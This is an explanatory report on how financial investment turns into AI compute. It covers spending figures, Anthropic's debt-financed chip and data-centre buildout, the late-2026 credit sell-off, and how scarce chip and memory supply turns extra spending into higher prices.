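# How financial investment relates to the compute, energy and labour limits on AI progress

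## The steps from money to AI capability

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) pays for the specialised computers, buildings, electricity and staff that developers need to build and run AI models. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, put the 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the 2024 level. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, not on running costs such as wages and electricity bills.

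Forecasters of AI progress often start from figures like this one, because money is easier to count than the resources it buys. But spending is only a rough guide to those resources. A billion dollars can pay for a hall of working computers, a building that will stand empty until its power connection arrives, or higher salaries for researchers a company already employs.

### Following a dollar

Investment can improve AI capability in six steps. A company raises money, spends it, receives chips, power or staff time in return, installs the computers, divides their capacity among several uses and, if the work goes well, produces a better model.

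Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that American companies file before they first sell shares to the public. Selling them at those prices would raise roughly $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. A company may hold the money it raises before spending it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. Its operating expenses over the preceding three months were $17.5 billion.

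AI developers spend much of their money on compute, the computing power used to develop or run AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, with about 42% going on compute for research and training, 28% on compute to serve customers, and 30% on staff and everything else. The proportions vary a good deal between companies. Z.ai, a smaller Chinese developer, spent about 59%, 3% and 38% on the same three categories in the first half of 2025.

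Most of this compute is rented. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The same computers therefore appear as capital expenditure in the owner's accounts and as a running cost in the tenant's, so adding the two counts them twice.

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, Nvidia's H100 chip costs about $30,000 and can perform around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Someone who buys a few of these chips therefore gets about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year for each dollar spent.

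That is a ceiling, since no chip works at full speed all the time. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed that the main phase of training runs at 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed, and that renting one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At $2 an hour and a quarter of peak speed, a dollar buys half an hour on a chip as fast as the H100, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

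Chips also need a data centre to run in. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes use, costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers, the machines that hold the chips, make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning it. The rest pays for things that do no computing themselves but that the servers need to work.

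Chip counts are a poor measure of how much computing power a company has obtained, because newer chips do more, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100s. The conversion can make a large difference within a few months. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chip company Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent in units, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* records a doubling in compute because the newer chips were more powerful.

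One weakness of the H100-equivalent is that it is based on chips' specifications on paper. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents misses most of that difference.

Once the computers are running, AI developers use them to train models, to run models for users (inference) and to carry out research experiments. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for training and research combined, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Within the second half, experiments probably took far more compute than the training of finished models. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and that only about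 10 percent of it went to the final training runs of models that it released. The share was 12 percent for Z.ai and 23 percent for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars.

The last step, from compute to a better model, also depends on software. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with fewer operations. Studies that *GATE* draws on found that the compute needed to reach a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, halves every 9 to 16 months. Economists and developers account for both hardware and software with effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

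A better model does not necessarily require a larger training run. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of the earlier GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate, even though the company's yearly spending on research and training compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. The size of the final run alone would therefore have been a misleading guide to OpenAI's spending on compute.

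### Price times quantity

One piece of arithmetic connects the money to the resources. For anything that a company buys,

**spending = price × quantity.**

This is an identity, true by definition. Its use comes from the version for changes over time:

**growth in quantity ≈ growth in spending − growth in price.**

If a firm spends 10 percent more on chips and each chip costs 4 percent more, the firm gets about 6 percent more chips. Subtracting the percentages is accurate only for small changes. For the very large changes common in AI, the growth factor of the number of chips is the growth factor of spending divided by the growth factor of the price.

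OpenAI's spending on compute, for example, has been growing about threefold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, from about 103,000 to 386,000 and then to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Since compute grew roughly fourfold a year while spending grew about threefold, the price of a unit of compute fell by about a quarter each year. This result is rough because spending is measured over a whole year and capacity at the end of it, and because the 1.7 million could be anything from 1.25 to 2.2 million.

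A similar calculation for the whole market gives a similar result. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing 1.84 by 2.5 suggests that spending per unit of computing power fell by about a quarter. The agreement may be partly luck, since other companies also buy chips and capital expenditure includes buildings.

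The price per operation can fall even during a chip shortage, because each generation of chips does more work than the last. The shortage makes the price fall more slowly than it otherwise would.

The identity also explains why compute growth takes so much capital. If the price of compute falls by a quarter each year, a company that wants four times as much compute each year must triple its annual spending. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026. If that tripled each year, it would reach $450 billion in 2028. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines whether developers can keep raising that much money.

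### When more money buys little

When buyers spend more, they can raise both the price of a good and the quantity sold. How much each rises depends on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent. A concert hall with 2,000 seats has a supply elasticity of zero on the night of the concert. If the fans have twice as much to spend, they pay more for the same number of seats. Given a few months, the promoter can add dates, and the extra money starts to buy extra seats.

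The supply of computer chips cannot expand quickly in the short run. A new chip factory takes roughly 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to a study that *GATE* cites. In the model, each additional unit of compute therefore costs more the faster the world tries to expand its stock. This effect is unavoidable for the industry as a whole, though a single company buying a few hundred chips will hardly notice it.

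How much a company gains from one resource also depends on what else it has. Two inputs are complements when each is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes. They are substitutes when one can replace the other, like butter and margarine in a cake. Researchers and compute are somewhat complementary. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pointed out that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on the compute. The strength of this dependence is disputed. Economists express it with production functions, which are equations that relate inputs to output.

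Training and inference compute can substitute for each other within limits. A developer can match a larger model's performance by letting a smaller one work longer on each problem. *GATE* assumes that between ten and a hundred times more inference compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. After a few such substitutions, further gains require a larger training run.

When inputs are complements, the scarcest one limits output. This input is called the binding resource, and while it is short, adding more of the others achieves little or nothing. The value of one more unit of a scarce input is its shadow price. If a bakery has five bakers but only one oven, hiring a sixth baker will not increase sales, but buying a second oven would help. After a third or fourth oven, the bakers might become the limit instead. Similarly, a company that has chips in a warehouse and no electricity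 to run them gains nothing by buying more chips, so an investment figure that includes the purchase will overstate its progress.

### Why forecasters count money anyway

Money is a useful indicator because listed companies must report it every quarter, whereas few disclose their physical resources. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its computing capacity over several years, which it gave in units of electrical power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute. This would help, but outsiders still rely mostly on financial accounts. Even the best chip counts are based on financial data. Epoch AI estimates sales largely from chip designers' revenue and from prices, so an error in the assumed price causes an error in the estimated number of chips.

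Measuring in dollars also makes it possible to add up unlike inputs, such as electrical transformers and software engineers' work. The figures are available early, too. Fitzgerald's tally of company plans for 2026 was more than $640 billion in January and $720 billion to $740 billion in October, so forecasters had a first estimate of the year's spending before most of the computers had been built.

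Spending figures can give a wrong picture of the resources in four ways. First, they can count different things. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported a plan, while a week later Nolan reported total commitments of $895.4 billion, most of them for compute and infrastructure. Second, the money may be spent over many years. At the rate of Anthropic's third-quarter expenses, commitments of that size would take almost thirteen years to spend. Third, money already spent may not have bought compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that part of the cloud companies' capital expenditure goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity and to the upkeep of existing systems. Fourth, not all the compute reaches the developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025.

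Prices are another source of error, because they differ between buyers as well as between years. Anthropic told investors that compute under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, and it blamed the difference for much of its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. A company that needs compute quickly can therefore increase its spending faster than its compute.

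Spending on AI takes time to have an effect. Chips may not be installed until weeks or months after delivery. Delays can also change the spending figures. For example, Microsoft lowered its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Without that explanation, the cut might be mistaken for a loss of confidence in AI.

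Higher wages reduce the amount of research a developer gets for its money, just as higher chip prices reduce the amount of compute. If a developer raises the pay of its existing researchers by a fifth, its research budget grows but they work the same number of hours. Other staff costs have the same effect. Anthropic's expenses for the third quarter of 2026 included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches its employees' charitable donations, which bought no chips or extra hours of research.

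## What funding figures count, and when money itself runs short

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had contracts to pay about $900 billion, mostly for computing, and was spending about $40 billion a year on compute. Either figure can appear in a headline about AI investment. Six kinds of figure are in common use: announced plans, purchase commitments, capital raised, debt drawn, capital expenditure and operating spending. They cover different stages of a project, so adding them together counts the same computers more than once.

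### The six kinds of figure

A company can raise, cut or drop an announced spending plan without breaking a contract. Even plans for the current year change a lot. Wall Street's consensus forecast of AI capital expenditure in 2026, which closely follows the companies' own plans, rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

A purchase commitment is a signed contract to pay, so it is firmer than a plan, but the payments may stretch over decades. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion, of which only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of the total falls due before the end of 2030. Two *Fortune* articles on the company's original filing, published within two days of each other, gave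 different totals in their headlines. The figure was $441 billion in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) and up to $567 billion in Forlini's article. Anthropic had already committed itself to the larger sum, although Forlini's headline called it a plan. About $417 billion of it was for deals that start in 2026 or 2027, and the rest was for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

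Capital raised is money that investors have agreed to put into a company, and it can arrive late or with conditions. When OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, it received $10 billion at once, as Heninger (2025) noted in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*. The other $30 billion was due by the end of the year, and $20 billion of that depended on the company restructuring. Not all of the money raised goes to AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, priced an $84.75 billion share sale in June 2026, but FactSet (2026) found that $40 billion of it was mainly to cover the tax on employees' share awards.

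Debt works in a similar way. Lenders often agree to a maximum and pay it out in instalments, so a borrower with a "$35 billion loan" may have received very little of it so far. The part received is called the amount drawn.

Capital expenditure is closer to the physical resources, though companies define it differently. FactSet expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $690 billion in cash in their 2026 financial years. The companies' own guidance for calendar 2026 was higher, at almost $800 billion, because it included finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases) and customers' prepayments. Neither figure includes about $820 billion of lease-related commitments not yet recorded as liabilities on the companies' balance sheets. Part of the growth in capital expenditure also comes from higher memory chip prices.

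For a developer that rents its computers, operating spending is the best guide to how much compute it is using now. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI.

### Anthropic's $50 billion buildout

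In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project. Companies set up for the purpose, not Anthropic, took out the loans, which Anthropic's rent is meant to repay.

The larger part paid for chips. Lenders led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to buy more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. The borrower, AI XPV Platform, is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to carry out a particular transaction. It buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt, and if they stop, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

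The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, over a little more than a year. Epoch AI expected the lenders to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. A forecaster who read in August 2026 that Anthropic had secured $34.5 billion of chips, and counted that sum as compute, would have been about a year early.

Broadcom, which sells the TPUs, backs $30 billion of this debt but puts in no cash at the start. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then pays the lenders it supports whatever they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

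The debt comes in three layers, or tranches. The safest, of $6 billion, pays one percentage point more than US government bonds. The next, of $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent. Broadcom supports both. The last, of $4.5 billion, pays 8.5 percent. It has no support from Broadcom and is repaid only after the other two.

Lenders ask for a higher rate when they see a greater chance of loss, so the gap of 2.75 percentage points shows what they charge for relying on Anthropic and the resale value of its racks. The lenders at 5.75 percent have Broadcom's support and also get paid first. Because the gap reflects both protections, Epoch AI treats it as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's promise. On $24 billion, 2.75 percent comes to $660 million a year. The 8.5 percent tranche is also evidence that some investors would lend without a guarantor, although it makes up only 13 percent of the total.

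The second part of the debt, about $15.2 billion, pays for data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. At each of five sites, a separate project company borrows the money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. In exchange for this promise at the Lake Mariner site, Google received rights to acquire shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

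The capacity and debt in the table below are Epoch AI's figures, and the last column divides one by the other.

| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
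| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |

River Bend carries over 70 percent more debt per megawatt than Abernathy. Some of the difference may come from how much each developer pays from its own funds, so the size of a loan is a poor guide to the capacity it helps fund. The Lake Mariner loan has an interest rate of 7.75 percent, higher than the main chip tranche's, despite Google's support. Epoch AI attributes this to lenders also worrying about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

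Anyone who adds up press reports can easily count this project three times, as a $50 billion plan, as nearly $50 billion of debt, and as part of Anthropic's commitments, since the company has promised enough rent to service that debt. That makes about $150 billion for one set of chips and buildings. As the racks arrive, the owner records the purchase and the tenant records the rent, so, as usual, adding their accounts together counts some of the same spending twice. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found the chip vehicle's debt spread across the filings of four other companies.

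Funding figures also overlap when suppliers buy shares in their customers. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, and it also rents computers to Anthropic. When Anthropic spends Amazon's money on Amazon's computers, the same dollars count as capital raised, then as Anthropic's operating spending and Amazon's revenue, and Amazon can then use them for capital expenditure.

### Most AI compute lies outside the leading developers

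Even a correct industry total would not measure what the developers of the most advanced models have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents of working AI compute at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had less than a quarter of that. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but used much of it for cloud customers and for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. The remaining chips served smaller developers, users of freely downloadable models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics.

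In September 2026 Epoch AI published separate estimates for five leading developers: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI. These total 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million. If chips took six months to enter service instead of three, only about 12 million would have been working, and the five would have had just over half. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that most compute lies outside these five developers.

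Leading AI developers hold a limited share of the world's compute, so they can grow faster than the industry by taking capacity from other users. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. A developer can also raise its spending and compute without adding to the world's stock, by renting existing chips. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

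This can continue only until the room runs out. If the leaders' compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and the world's by a factor of 3, the leaders' share grows by a factor of 4/3:

**share after t years = starting share × (4/3)ᵗ.**

Epoch AI used 20 percent as an illustrative starting share for OpenAI and Anthropic together. From there, the share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent in five. If other leading developers grow as quickly, room for growth runs out sooner.

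After that, the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as the industry's chip production. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its AI capital spending every year, even allowing for better chips. Starting from Epoch AI's figure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 percent of world output, which Heninger puts at $111 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise compute would grow more slowly. It would still grow, because even constant spending adds chips each year and each generation of chips is more powerful.

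### Could the money run out sooner?

Heninger estimated how much capital three AI companies had received from investors between their founding and September 2025: $62 billion for OpenAI, growing 2.2-fold a year; $30 billion for Anthropic, growing 3.5-fold; and $22 billion for xAI, growing 3.3-fold. He then extended these trends, "recklessly" in his own word, and compared them with the pools of money the companies might draw from.

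| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | $280 billion | $270 billion | $230 billion | US venture capital funds: $1.2 trillion |
| July 2030 | $3 trillion | $12 trillion | $8 trillion | Sovereign wealth funds: $14.3 trillion |
| July 2033 | $34 trillion | $520 trillion | $310 trillion | All the world's wealth: about $500 trillion |

The last row is impossible, so before 2033 the trends must slow or AI must create much of the wealth that pays for it. They had not slowed by mid-2026. According to Your AI Reference (2026), Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round that closed around the end of May. That brought its total to at least $95 billion, compared with the roughly $75 billion that Heninger's trend implied. OpenAI raised $122 billion in its March round, almost twice everything it had received before.

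Heninger assumed that the capital a company receives is proportional to the capital it needs, meaning that companies spend most of what they raise. Anthropic's finances show how weak that relationship can be. At the end of September 2026, the company had a good deal of cash and unused credit. Its $50 billion buildout relies on loans to other companies, which a tally of Anthropic's own fundraising leaves out. Customers also pay for more of the compute than Heninger could have expected. In 2025, Anthropic's "base case" for its revenue in all of 2027 was $12 billion. It took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, about twice what it spent on compute, according to Forlini.

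Heninger had concluded that either revenue would have to beat the companies' projections or the growth of capital would slow. Anthropic's revenue did beat its projection. His figures are best read as a limit on how far the developers could get on outside capital alone.

Epoch AI used the Anthropic case to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's expansion, although the company had less than $9 billion in yearly revenue when it announced the plan, and they arranged much of the financing before its revenue rose sharply. Other developers should be able to copy the arrangement, and each loan that performs well should make the next one easier to arrange.

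This is good evidence for a buildout of that size, but weaker evidence for the larger one planned next. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want the same platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. If each gigawatt needed as much debt as the first, that would take close to $700 billion, about as much as the total debt of the five large cloud companies in mid-2026. Anthropic could also show its lenders unusually fast growth. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's promises to suppliers are firm while its customers can leave at any time. The guarantee depends on the guarantor's finances, and a collapse in AI demand that stopped Anthropic's payments would probably also hurt Broadcom's chip sales and the resale value of the racks.

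### The large companies outspend their cash

The guarantors and cloud owners also have limited budgets. For years they paid for data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before investment spending. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 onwards. Capital expenditure was growing by about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow by about 23 percent. On those trends, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Using other starting dates for the cash-flow trend put the crossing between the second and fourth quarters.

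Capital expenditure overtook operating cash flow about when expected. In the third quarter, free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and +$18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Alphabet's turned negative two quarters earlier than Epoch AI's trend implied, and Meta's a full year earlier. However, a single quarter can mislead, and Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of unsold TPUs.

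A company with negative free cash flow must use its savings, borrow or sell shares. It can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years of its use. Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). According to FactSet, new borrowing by the five companies rose from 9 percent of their capital expenditure in their 2024 financial years to 32 percent in the twelve months to mid-2026. Yet four of the five still owed no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle owed far more, and the rating agency S&P cut its rating to the lowest investment-grade level.

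In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the large companies' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. He manages bond funds that may hold these companies' debt, which would give him an interest in the outcome. If he is right, they will depend on outside investors for at least two more years.

### The sell-off of October to December 2026

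Those investors became more cautious in the autumn. Meta's shares fell 7 percent the day after its results, and Alphabet's fell 12.6 percent, its largest one-day fall as a listed company. On 5 November the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite each lost a record amount of market value in a day, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, and Xinhua reported a further drop in AI shares on 4 December.

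A fall in share prices makes it more expensive for a company to raise new money by selling shares, but it doesn't reduce the money the company has already raised. At the $965 billion valuation of its spring funding round, Anthropic could raise $60 billion by selling a stake of about 6 percent. At half that valuation, it would have to sell 12 percent.

Borrowing also became more expensive, much more so for weak borrowers than for strong ones. In early November, investment-grade AI companies paid 1.48 percentage points more than the US government, compared with 0.77 points for the rest of the market. Weaker borrowers included developers and "neoclouds", newer firms that rent out AI chips. They had raised $37 billion for American data centres in 2026 through junk bonds, which rating agencies class as risky, and the yields had reached double digits, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data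 Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds* (2026). Bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, fell below 80 cents on the dollar in October and yielded almost 15 percent, according to 赵's *不只是Coreweave，数据中心债券正遭到“集体抛售”*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

A higher interest rate makes compute bought with borrowed money more expensive. For a buyer who repays a five-year loan in equal yearly instalments, a rise from 5.75 to 8.5 percent adds about 8 percent to each payment. A rise to 15 percent adds about 27 percent, enough to cancel roughly one year's fall in the price of compute. The effect is larger for buildings because their loans run longer. Over twenty years, the same rise to 15 percent adds 87 percent. Higher rates can also leave a project with almost no profit. 董, in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, gives the example of a project that needs to return 12 percent and has to borrow at close to that rate.

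Large borrowers could still find lenders, so money had not become the binding resource for the industry as a whole. Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and others borrowed another $67 billion between late October and 5 November, in the middle of the sell-off. That brought the large cloud companies' borrowing for the year to $296 billion, above the $250 billion that Goldman Sachs had forecast, and the bank expected them to borrow another $440 billion in 2027. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 because deliveries were late, not because it lacked funds.

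For small developers and neoclouds, money may well have become the limit. Their trouble could spread, and it matters to the leading AI developers, who rent from neoclouds. By late October the cost of insuring Broadcom's debt against default had risen to a level more typical of junk-rated borrowers, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). Broadcom's promise had made most of Anthropic's chip loans cheap. The trading firm Citadel Securities warned about the large companies' exposure but did not predict a credit crunch.

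Over a longer period, lenders' willingness to keep lending depends on whether AI earns enough to repay them. 赵 reported that the consultancy Gartner calculated that data-centre operators need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their costs and earn a reasonable return, but expected AI services to bring them no more than $3.6 trillion. Forecasts of AI revenue have been badly wrong before, and at Anthropic they were far too low.

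Physical delays can also cause money to run short. About $18 billion of loans for an Oracle data centre in New Mexico fell to distressed prices in October after delays in getting permission for the project's power supply. Ludovic Subran, chief investment officer of the insurer Allianz, said lenders had charged too little for this kind of risk. Tom Murphy, who runs a bond team at the asset manager Columbia Threadneedle, thought local opposition to new projects had made working data centres more valuable.

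## How scarce chips and memory turn spending into higher prices

Large AI companies could still raise money in late 2026, but how much compute it bought depended on how far chip and memory makers could expand production, because buyers competing for a nearly fixed supply mostly bid up its price. The supply elasticity, ε, determines how extra spending divides between a larger quantity and a higher price.

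### The formula

Suppose that suppliers sell a quantity

**Q = A × P^ε,**

where P is the price and A stands for everything else that affects supply, such as the number of factories and how advanced they are. Buyers spend S = P × Q, so P = S/Q. Putting this into the first equation gives Q = A × (S/Q)^ε, and collecting the Qs on one side gives

**Q = A^(1/(1+ε)) × S^(ε/(1+ε)).**

While A stays the same, quantity grows as spending to the power ε/(1+ε), and price grows as spending to the power 1/(1+ε). If the elasticity ε is 0.5, these powers are one third and two thirds, so doubling spending raises quantity by 26 percent and price by 59 percent.

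| Supply elasticity | Quantity if spending doubles | Price if spending doubles | Spending needed to double the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1.00 | × 2.00 | no amount is enough |
| 0.1 | × 1.07 | × 1.88 | × 2,048 |
| 0.5 | × 1.26 | × 1.59 | × 8 |
| 1 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 | × 4 |
| 2 | × 1.59 | × 1.26 | × 2.8 |
| 10 | × 1.88 | × 1.07 | × 2.1 |

The last column matters most to a forecaster. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the quantity costs eight times as much, so anyone who assumes that eight times the budget buys eight times the compute overestimates the compute by a factor of four.

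The formula assumes one price for all buyers, a constant elasticity and an unchanged A. None of these assumptions holds exactly for AI hardware. Large buyers have contracts at older prices. Elasticity is close to zero for next month's deliveries and much higher over five years, because companies have time to build factories. A also rises every year as chip designs improve.

### Why output rises slowly

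AI servers need working memory, called DRAM, which holds the data a processor is using. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a fast kind of DRAM, stacked in layers beside the AI processor. Servers also store data on solid-state drives, whose NAND flash chips keep their contents when the power is off.

Chip factories cost so much to build that their owners run them day and night whenever demand is good. When demand jumps, they have little idle equipment to switch on, and a new factory takes about two years. Makers of advanced AI processors have the same problem, and they also need a separate set of plants to join each processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Extra processors can't be used until those plants have the capacity to handle them.

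Memory companies were also slow to invest. *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025), by the market research firm TrendForce, forecast only a modest rise in their capital spending for 2026, although higher prices had made them more profitable. Much of the money was for better production processes rather than extra capacity, and TrendForce expected additional investment to have a "minimal impact" on the amount of memory produced that year.

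Memory companies can make more of one kind of memory by making less of another. Samsung and SK Hynix, for example, planned to reduce or limit investment in NAND flash and concentrate on DRAM and HBM. HBM and ordinary DRAM also compete for the same silicon wafers, so when AI chip buyers secure more HBM, they leave less capacity for the memory in ordinary servers, laptops and phones.

In July 2026 TrendForce estimated that DRAM supply would fall short of demand by only 1 to 2 percent that year. That is the gap left after high prices had already driven some buyers out of the market. Smartphone production was on course to fall by 15 to 20 percent in 2026, according to Circuits Assembly, partly because of weak consumer demand and expensive components. The Business Times' *AI boom drives memory chip prices to 'insane' levels in US* (2026) reported that memory costing $100 six months earlier was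 selling for $300.

So cloud companies can get more memory even when the factories can't make much more, by outbidding everyone else. Let s be the server buyers' share of output, and let η be the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent. The elasticity of the supply available to server buyers is then

**(ε + (1 − s) × η) / s.**

HBM and standard server modules make up about 51 percent of the DRAM supply in 2026. If factory output had an elasticity of 0.1 and other buyers' demand had an elasticity (η) of 0.3, values chosen only for illustration, server buyers would face a supply elasticity of about 0.48. Doubling their spending would then get them 25 percent more memory. If their share were 80 percent, the elasticity would be 0.2 and doubling their spending would get them 12 percent more, because less memory would be going to phones and laptops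 that could be diverted to servers.

### The price rises of 2026

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast in August that the major cloud companies' capital expenditure would rise by 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027. Memory, including NAND flash, would take 47 percent of that spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Contract prices for server DRAM rose by 64 percent in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected them to rise by about another 270 percent in 2026. The two increases would make server memory about six times as expensive by the end of 2026 as it was in mid-2025. Prices of solid-state drives for data centres rose about four and a half times over the same eighteen months.

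The 270 percent increase compares prices at the end of 2025 with prices at the end of 2026. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) gives the quarterly increases for DDR5, the current standard server DRAM: 93 to 98 percent, then 53 to 58, 13 to 18 and 3 to 8. Compounding the midpoints brings the price to 3.7 times its starting level, which is the same 270 percent increase. Most of the rise came in the first half, so the average price over 2026 was about three times the late-2025 level. If prices stopped rising in December, the 2027 average would still be about 21 percent above the 2026 average.

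Gartner (2026) forecast that worldwide memory revenue would rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, while revenue from all other chips would rise by 22 percent. Memory makers could not expand production nearly fourfold in a year, so most of the increase in memory revenue must come from higher prices.

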